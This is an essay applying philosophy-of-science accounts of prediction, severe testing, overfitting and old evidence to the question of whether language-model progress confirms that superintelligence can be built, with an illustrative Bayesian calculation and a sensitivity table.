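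In the debate about superintelligence, the central idea is the premise that it can be built. The route to building it is like the wavelength, because proponents who settled on scaled neural networks after 2020 chose that route based on the progress itself. By Worrall's standard, the progress is a strong reason for someone who already accepts the premise to prefer scaled networks to a seed AI or brain emulation, but it is no reason to accept the premise.

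That verdict seems too harsh, because the same observations can both fill in a detail of a theory and support it. Physicists work out the wavelength from the spacing of the bands, but the wave theory already gave them a reason to expect bands, whatever the wavelength was. Likewise, proponents needed to see *which* method produced broad competence before they could fill in the route, but the fact that *some* method produced it is more likely if the premise is true than if there is a barrier below the human level. Proponents can count this fact in the premise's favour, though they can't claim to have known the method in advance.

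Proponents would get the fuller kind of support only if they used the scaled-network version to make a successful prediction that someone who believes in a ceiling would not have made. Better exam results do not qualify, because a believer in a ceiling who trusted the scaling laws could have predicted them too. Proofs of major theorems that the best mathematicians had tried and failed to prove would be a much better test.

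### Would the premise have failed if it were false?

In *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts* (Mayo, 2014), Deborah Mayo argues that philosophers should ask whether a hypothesis passed a severe test, meaning that it would probably not have fitted the data so well if it were false. Her example is a dent somebody made in her 1976 Camaro. She looked near the scene for a car whose tail fin matched the dent, and the police had its driver, Smith, come back and reverse into her car again. The fin fitted perfectly and had silver paint on it. On her account, the dent was good evidence against Smith even though she had used it to find him, because such a close match would have been very unlikely if he had not done it.

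Searching through many factors can also make a test worthless, because a positive result becomes likely even when there is nothing to find. If a researcher checks 20 factors that have no effect, and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking significant by luck, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will.

The claim that a network trained mainly on text can become broadly competent resembles the claim about Smith. Many people accepted it only after seeing GPT-4, but the evidence for it is very good, because GPT-4 could hardly have done so many different things if the claim were false. The claim that people can build a superintelligence has not passed a test like that.

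Progress in language models has tested fairly severely whether a barrier below the human level would prevent superintelligence. It hasn't severely tested whether a ceiling near the human level would, because developers could have got this far just as easily if there were one. Mayo makes a similar point about the 1919 eclipse, which severely tested what general relativity implies about the bending of light but not the whole theory.

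Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, warns against treating data as good evidence for a hypothesis just because one rival fits the data much worse, when other rivals remain. A single white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, so it favours the claim that 90 per cent of swans are white over that rival as strongly as evidence can. But it does little to show that the figure is 90 per cent rather than 30. Someone who argues that progress in language models confirms that superintelligence can be built makes this mistake if the only rival they consider is that machines lack some necessary ingredient.

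Sceptics can make a similar mistake. Mayo quotes the statistician George Barnard's point that there is always a rival hypothesis on which things had to turn out exactly as they did. For example, someone could say that there is a ceiling just above whatever the best model can do this month. This fits every result perfectly, so anyone who looks only at fit should prefer it to the premise. But it was very improbable before the results came in, because there was no reason to pick that ceiling over thousands of others. Another objection, from Mayo, is that a sceptic who moves the ceiling after each new model would have found one that fitted whatever happened, so the fit is no evidence for the ceiling.

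Proponents who would have stayed just as confident if language models had stalled have a related problem, because they were not treating the models as a test. The models can still be a test for everyone else. Mayo distinguishes a hypothesis that will fit whatever the data are from one that will fit whether or not it is true. Proponents' stubbornness does not affect how likely developers were to succeed if the premise was false.

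### The danger of overfitting

Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a problem only if it leads to overfitting. Measurements contain errors, and a complicated enough curve can pass through every point, errors included. It will then predict the next point badly. Douglas and Magnus give the example of a neural network that learns to tell rocks from mines by their sonar echoes. If the network has too much internal structure, it can memorise the echoes in its training data and then fail on new ones.

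The statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to balance fit against complexity. His score for a family of curves is

log P(data | best curve in the family) − *k*,

where *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose a straight line has two adjustable parameters and a log probability of −20, and a more complicated curve has six parameters and a log probability of −17. The curve fits better, but its score is −23 and the line's is −22, so the line should predict new data slightly better.

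Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator. Penny forms her theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie sees all the data before forming hers. We learn nothing more from knowing who predicted what if we can calculate the scores of both theories. But if we don't know what the theories are or how Penny and Annie built them, Penny's success is a reason to think that she did not overfit.

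The researchers who found the scaling laws were in Penny's position, since they fitted a curve to smaller models and GPT-3 later came close to it. The premise isn't overfitted either, but only because it is too vague to describe a curve.

Detailed stories about AI are at much greater risk. Someone in 2026 might claim that neural networks were bound to succeed first, that they had to learn from human writing, that they would be good at mathematics before they had good judgement, and that their progress would be smooth. Each claim may be reasonable, but if she added each one to explain something that had already happened, her story could fit the past very well and still be a poor guide to 2030. A sceptic who finds a separate excuse for every test that machines pass runs the same risk.

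Nobody can calculate Akaike's score for stories like these because there is no agreed way to count their adjustable parts. Douglas and Magnus think predictions are especially useful in such cases, because people have no formula for telling when they have adjusted a theory too much. So between two detailed accounts of AI, the better choice is the one whose author used it to predict the following few years successfully.

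### A reason to prefer accommodation

Some philosophers think prediction and accommodation support a theory equally well. Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that accommodation even has an advantage, because people are less likely to have manipulated or invented the data. Someone who has publicly predicted a result has a motive to make sure it appears, but nobody can distort data to protect a theory that has not yet been proposed.

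This is relevant to AI companies, which predicted that larger models would do better, raised a great deal of money on that basis, and often report the results themselves. None of this shows that they have cheated, but a good score on a test that a sceptic designed and an independent organisation ran deserves more weight than an equally impressive figure that a company measured itself. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence in this respect than Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads.

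If accommodating evidence supports a view roughly as much as predicting it does, it matters much less whether proponents predicted language models or fitted their view to them afterwards. The support then depends mainly on how likely the progress was if the premise is true, compared with how likely it was if the premise is false.

### Evidence that everyone already knows

This question raises a technical difficulty that philosophers call the problem of old evidence. Evidence confirms a hypothesis only if it raises the hypothesis's probability, but everyone who follows AI already knows what language models can do. If E is this evidence and H is the premise that superintelligence can be built, then for them P(E) = 1 and P(H | E) = P(H), so the evidence seems to confirm nothing. By the same reasoning, Mercury's orbit could not have supported general relativity, because Einstein already knew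 about it.

Howson's solution is to use the probabilities a person would have had if she had not known E. For language models, this means asking what a well-informed person should have expected in about 2015 if the premise were true, and what she should have expected if it were false.

The solution makes sense, but it is hard to carry out because people who know how something turned out tend to exaggerate how predictable it was. Forecasts from the time are a useful check. In 2022, for example, superforecasters gave an AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad. But each forecast averages over everything the forecaster thought might be true, and the calculation requires a separate probability under each hypothesis.

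### An illustrative calculation

The figures in this example are invented to show how the reasoning works. Someone in 2015 treats three hypotheses as the only possibilities. She gives a probability of 0.5 to the premise, 0.3 to a barrier below the human level, and 0.2 to a ceiling near the human level. If the premise is true, she thinks broadly competent machines have a 0.15 chance of appearing by 2026. She gives them the same chance if there is a ceiling, because a ceiling would not stop machines from reaching the human level. If there is a barrier, she gives them a chance of only 0.01.

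By Bayes' theorem, the new probability of each hypothesis is its old probability multiplied by the probability it gives to the evidence, divided by the total of these products:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E).

| Hypothesis | Probability in 2015 | Chance of broad competence by 2026 | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.69 |
| Barrier below the human level | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.03 |
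| Ceiling near the human level | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.030 | 0.28 |

The products add up to 0.108, so she had thought broad competence by 2026 fairly unlikely. Now that it has arrived, she gives the barrier almost no probability, and the other two hypotheses have gained in proportion to their earlier probabilities. The premise is still 2.5 times as probable as the ceiling.

So even if more evidence of the same kind ruled out the barrier completely, it would raise the premise's probability only to 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. If she had forgotten the ceiling and compared the premise only with the barrier, as in Mayo's swan example, she would have mistakenly got 0.96.

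A clearly superhuman result would separate the premise from the ceiling. Victories at chess do not count, because she already knew about them in 2015. Proofs of important theorems that had defeated mathematicians for generations might. Suppose that, given broad competence, the chance of such a result is 0.5 if the premise is true, 0.01 if there is a barrier, and 0.1 if there is a ceiling. When it appears, the probability of the premise becomes

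(0.69 × 0.5) / (0.69 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 0.01 + 0.28 × 0.1) ≈ 0.93.

The ceiling falls to about 0.07, so the premise is now 12.5 times as probable.

If no such result had appeared by the time she expected one, the premise would have fallen from 0.69 to about 0.56. She may also be unsure whether the result is real, since mathematicians have not yet checked all of OpenAI's manuscripts. If she is 80 per cent sure that the important proofs are correct, and otherwise there is no superhuman result, she should average the two answers:

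0.8 × 0.93 + 0.2 × 0.56 ≈ 0.85.

The same method shows what happens to the route. Suppose that in 2015 she thought that, if people could build a superintelligence, there was a 20 per cent chance that scaled networks would get there first. In that case she gave broad competence by 2026 a probability of 0.6, and if another method would get there first she gave it 0.0375. These figures average to the same 0.15 as before:

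0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.0375 = 0.15.

If people can build a superintelligence, the probability that scaled networks will be the first method to produce one rises from 20 to 80 per cent (0.12/0.15) after broad competence arrives. The probability of the premise, that people can build one at all, rises only from 50 to 69 per cent. Worrall's distinction is therefore a difference of degree here. The progress is strong evidence about the method for people who accept the premise, and weaker evidence for the premise itself.

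### Changing the inputs

The result depends much more on some of these figures than on others. Making all three chances of broad competence ten times smaller would change nothing, because only their ratios matter. The next table shows some changes that do affect the result. In each row, everything else stays as it was in the first calculation. The last column gives the probability of the premise after a superhuman result as well.

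| Change | Premise | Barrier | Ceiling | Premise after a superhuman result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.93 |
| Chance of broad competence is 0.10 if there is a barrier | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Chance of broad competence is 0.30 if there is a ceiling | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Starting probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Starting probabilities are 0.12, 0.80 and 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.88 |

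The last row describes someone who was almost sure there was a barrier. Language models should change her mind more than anyone else's in the table, since her confidence in the premise nearly quadruples. The person in the row above always thought a ceiling was the most likely obstacle. That person can accept that language models are broadly competent and still think, without making a mistake in reasoning, that people will probably never build a superintelligence.

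A critic may deny that language models are broadly competent in the relevant sense, perhaps because they are unreliable or fail at long research projects. If the critic is right, the evidence is that broad competence had *not* arrived by 2026. The probability of the premise then falls only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.48, because nobody in the example had been confident that broad competence would arrive so soon.

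Language models could be evidence against the premise. Someone might think that a machine capable of becoming superintelligent would probably have passed through the human range quickly, as Yudkowsky once expected, and that a ceiling would produce years of roughly human performance. She might then consider the progress more probable if there is a ceiling than if the premise is true. With the other figures unchanged, the premise becomes less probable than it was in 2015 if the probability of the progress given a ceiling exceeds 0.36. Few people seem to hold this view, but a proponent who predicted a rapid leap past human ability should explain why that probability is not so high.

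How much a superhuman result supports the premise depends mostly on how probable that result would be if there were a ceiling. The calculation used 0.1 for this probability. Someone who thinks mathematics is a special case, because a computer can check proofs, might use 0.4. The probability of the premise would then rise to only 0.76 instead of 0.93. That person could reasonably ask for a superhuman result in a field where answers can't be checked automatically, but would need to say beforehand what would count as one.
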